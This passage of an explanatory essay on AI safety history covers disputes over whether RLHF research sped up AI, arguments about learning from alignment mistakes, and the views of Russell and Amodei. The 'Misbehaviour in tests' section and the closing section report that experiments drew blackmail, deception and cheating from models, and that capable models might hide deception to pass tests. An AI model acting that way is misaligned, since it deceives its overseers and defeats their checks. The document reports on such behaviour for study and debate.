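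Another commenter asked how anybody could recognise a rationalisation without first showing that the harm outweighed the benefit. Ngo conceded that he couldn't show this, because it would require knowing what would have happened otherwise. He proposed judging people instead by conduct such as admitting mistakes and criticising their employers. This is a reasonable way to decide whom to trust, but a researcher who never criticised an employer may still have been right about the research.

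Readers also corrected parts of Ngo's history:

- He had cited OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve as they grow, as research that Amodei was unwilling to hold back. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI had withheld it for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo retracted the claim.
- Yudkowsky turned out to have praised a follow-up to the human feedback experiments, because its authors had measured how the method breaks down under too much pressure. Ngo said this moved him slightly towards seeing the research as a reasonable bet at the time.
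- Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed with much of the history but said it didn't describe his own reasoning. He had told colleagues at the time that some of their arguments were bad, including the claim that letting a model browse the internet would make it more honest.

Gao's comment makes it harder to say that the whole field was deceiving itself. At least some people inside the company recognised that the arguments were weak, and the company continued the projects anyway.

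### Did human feedback speed up AI?

The best-documented argument about acceleration concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback and released in November 2022. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended his part in developing the method between 2017 and 2020. He thought researchers needed to build a basic solution before they could study how it failed or persuade others to work on harder problems. He had considered using a program to imitate the human judges, but Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that using real people would be more compelling.

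Christiano also argued that the harm was small. He wrote that companies could have trained chatbots almost as well by having them imitate good answers, and that somebody would have developed training with human feedback once it mattered commercially. He guessed "wildly" that his work at OpenAI had accelerated AI by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

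Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was astonished. He thought human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less famous GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had added the equivalent of $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano thought the $10 billion figure was far too high until he learned that Habryka was counting total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. That made it an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was happy to accept.

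Christiano then estimated that ChatGPT's release would make advanced AI arrive one to four weeks sooner, and Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Habryka credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which by his figures would be at least four to eight weeks. Both estimates were guesses by people with a stake in the answer, but even Habryka, the critic, estimated months rather than years. He was more worried that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race, which could make AI harder to regulate.

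Several pieces of evidence bear on how much ChatGPT owed to human feedback, and each has a flaw:

| Evidence | What it suggests | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained with human feedback, was only modestly better than text-davinci-002, according to Christiano | Human feedback added little | The older model had learned from answers that people rated highly, so it had also benefited from human judgement |
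| OpenAI's evaluators preferred a small model trained with human feedback to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger | It added a great deal | The small model had trained on the evaluators' own preferences, so its advantage may have been exaggerated |
| Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, apparently did without it and behaved erratically | Companies needed it | How Microsoft trained Sydney was a guess, and other training methods might have worked if Microsoft had used them well |

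The comparison with GPT-3 also depends on which version the evaluators saw. Ngo added in brackets that that version had been trained on example answers. If it hadn't been, the result would show only that some training is better than none, which Christiano never disputed.

Ngo also quotes Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who had expected the method to fail on Sparrow, his company's chatbot. Hassabis said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Since he had doubted the method, he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its importance. The evidence suggests that Christiano underestimated what human feedback did for chatbots, but it doesn't settle how long companies would have taken without his work.

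Christiano pointed out that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and he thought Schulman would have done something equally good anyway. Habryka did not consider him an independent example, because Schulman had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Ngo went further, arguing that researchers who cared about alignment had helped to build ChatGPT, Sparrow and Anthropic's first Claude. Each group could say that somebody else would do the work if they didn't, but that was often another group of alignment researchers.

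If human feedback would have arrived two years later without Christiano, his work brought both its commercial uses and its benefits for safety research forward by two years. It would be inconsistent to credit him with all of the benefits but excuse the acceleration on the grounds that somebody else would have caused it. Christiano accepted this and told a critic that the harm "must be quantitatively compared" with the good, but nobody has made that comparison convincingly.

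The charge of acceleration is probably stronger against the people who made language models larger. Amodei led that scaling, partly for the sake of safety research, and it produced the model that human feedback later made easier to use. Ngo says Christiano opposed the scaling strategy inside OpenAI, but Christiano's reputation still helped convince outsiders that the company was serious about safety. Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat presumably did too.

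### The case for learning from mistakes

In 2019, AI Impacts interviewed five people who were relatively optimistic about advanced AI, mainly because they expected AI to improve gradually and people to fix problems as they appeared. Yudkowsky rejects this reasoning. Rohin Shah, then at Russell's centre in Berkeley, expected AI systems to fail in minor ways before they could fail catastrophically. He thought developers would learn from the failures rather than just patch the system and release it again. He gave a 90% chance that things would go well without extra work by people concerned about existential risk.

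This optimism still left a 10% chance that things would not go well, so it was not complacent in the ordinary sense. Christiano argued that failing to solve a problem after a few attempts was weak evidence that it was very hard, because researchers often get nowhere at first and then succeed after ten years. Adam Gleave, at Berkeley, expected developers to make an effort but worried that people in the field were more interested in impressive results than in reliable engineering.

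Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, noticed that many of the interviewees' arguments were predictions about how companies and researchers would behave, rather than technical arguments. An economist or a sociologist might predict that behavior better. AI Impacts had also chosen its interviewees for their optimism, so the interviews show what optimists believed but not how common optimists were.

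Events have supported part of their case. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reported in 2026 that some researchers had become much less worried. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming that alignment research made no further progress. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research.

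Transformer gave two main reasons for optimism. In 2015, Russell and his colleagues assumed that a machine would have to work out human values from scratch, but language models learn a great deal about them from their training text. AI has also advanced in fairly small steps, so researchers could make mistakes with one model and correct them in the next. Garriga-Alonso doesn't expect any single model to give its owner, or itself, a decisive advantage over everyone else.

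These are good reasons to be less worried than in 2014. But a machine that understands what people want will not necessarily do it, and small steps help only if researchers notice the mistakes. Dalrymple's lower figure, a 5% chance of extinction, is also still alarming.

Jan Leike, who worked on the backflip experiment and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, also thinks researchers can improve their safeguards step by step. But he told Transformer that they were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models weren't really superhuman yet. "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved," he said. His colleague Evan Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, agreed that the crucial problem was supervising systems smarter than people. Greenblatt said that once models were far beyond human ability, "lots of stuff starts breaking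 down."

Chris Olah, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, running from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the unsolved mathematical problem P versus NP, to impossible. In 2026 one alignment researcher tried to place the field on this scale by estimating years of work, largely with the help of chatbots. By these extremely rough estimates, making steam engines reasonably safe took perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, reaching the Moon took about 3.5 million, and alignment had received between 3,600 and 27,000. The researcher guessed that alignment was harder than steam engines but probably easier than Apollo, that 10–20% of the work was done, and that at the current rate it would not be finished in time. Someone can therefore find alignment quite tractable without being reassured.

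*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even this level of difficulty could be fatal. Someone building the first steam-powered vehicle with only steam pumps to go on would never have heard of brakes, and might well leave them out. Real engineers could crash and add brakes to the next model, but someone who would die from the first mistake could not. Yudkowsky and the optimists therefore disagree less about how hard the engineering is than about how many failures people can survive.

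### Misbehaviour in tests

Researchers can now try to produce misbehaviour in a real model, rather than wait for it to appear, and then test whether a remedy works. The models in these experiments are called "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other species that biologists study. Hubinger has described the experiments as "a testing ground for iteration". Transformer reports that research designed to draw out misbehaviour has found blackmail, deception and cheating. Because the researchers were looking for such behaviour, the results don't show how common it is in ordinary use.

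Yudkowsky expects worse from more capable systems. In his TED talk (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*), he said that giving a system a thumbs up when people like the result does not produce a mind that wants nice things in a way that generalises. However, he was talking about systems smarter than their trainers, while these experiments use models that researchers can still examine.

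Finding misbehaviour in a laboratory gives developers a chance to correct it before it does serious harm, but only as long as their tests catch it. A more capable model that had learned to hide its deception would pass the tests, and developers would not know that anything needed correcting.

Yudkowsky's case depends on the assumption that people will one day get no second try, and the experiments can't test that either. But the blackmail and deception count against the most reassuring headlines of 2016 and 2017, which presented control of AI as a trick researchers had more or less found.

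### How Russell and Amodei describe the risk now

In 2015 Russell expected the market to deliver safe AI, arguing that nobody would buy a robot that cooked the cat. According to Transformer, he said in December 2025 that safe, aligned AI was possible but that companies would not build it without regulation. They would have to make their systems "millions of times safer", he said, to bring the risk down to the level people accept from nuclear reactors or asteroid strikes.

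A calculation shows where a number like that could come from. Suppose people would tolerate a one in ten million chance of disaster, a made-up figure, and that the present chance is 25%. Companies would then have to make AI 2.5 million times safer (0.25 / 0.0000001). Customers are unlikely to demand this, because they can see that a robot has cooked a cat but can't see whether a company has reduced a small chance of catastrophe to a much smaller one. A company that spent years on that reduction would lose sales to one that didn't.

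In 2014, Musk proposed regulation, while Russell and his colleagues asked for research. Russell now calls for both, because he is still confident that the problem can be solved but no longer confident that companies will choose to solve it. Greenblatt similarly believes that the existential risk from misaligned AI depends very much on how hard people try, and he has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce it to 7%.

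The 25% in the calculation is Amodei's estimate of the chance that things will go "really, really badly". It is closer to his earlier views than it sounds. In 2017 he put the odds that a way to make AI safe would become clear at perhaps better than even, which also left a large chance of failure. But he was then advising people to study mundane problems in existing systems, and he now runs one of the companies building the most powerful systems.

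Amodei has also become more specific about where the feedback loop might break. He has written that problems are especially likely when AI systems become more powerful than humans, because they can then do many more things, including hiding their actions or deceiving people about them. This is close to Yudkowsky's objection of 2016, although Amodei still expects to learn from each generation of models. Ngo finds Amodei's position hard to accept because Anthropic says it has to stay at the front of a race that, in Ngo's view, Amodei helped to start when he scaled up language models at OpenAI.
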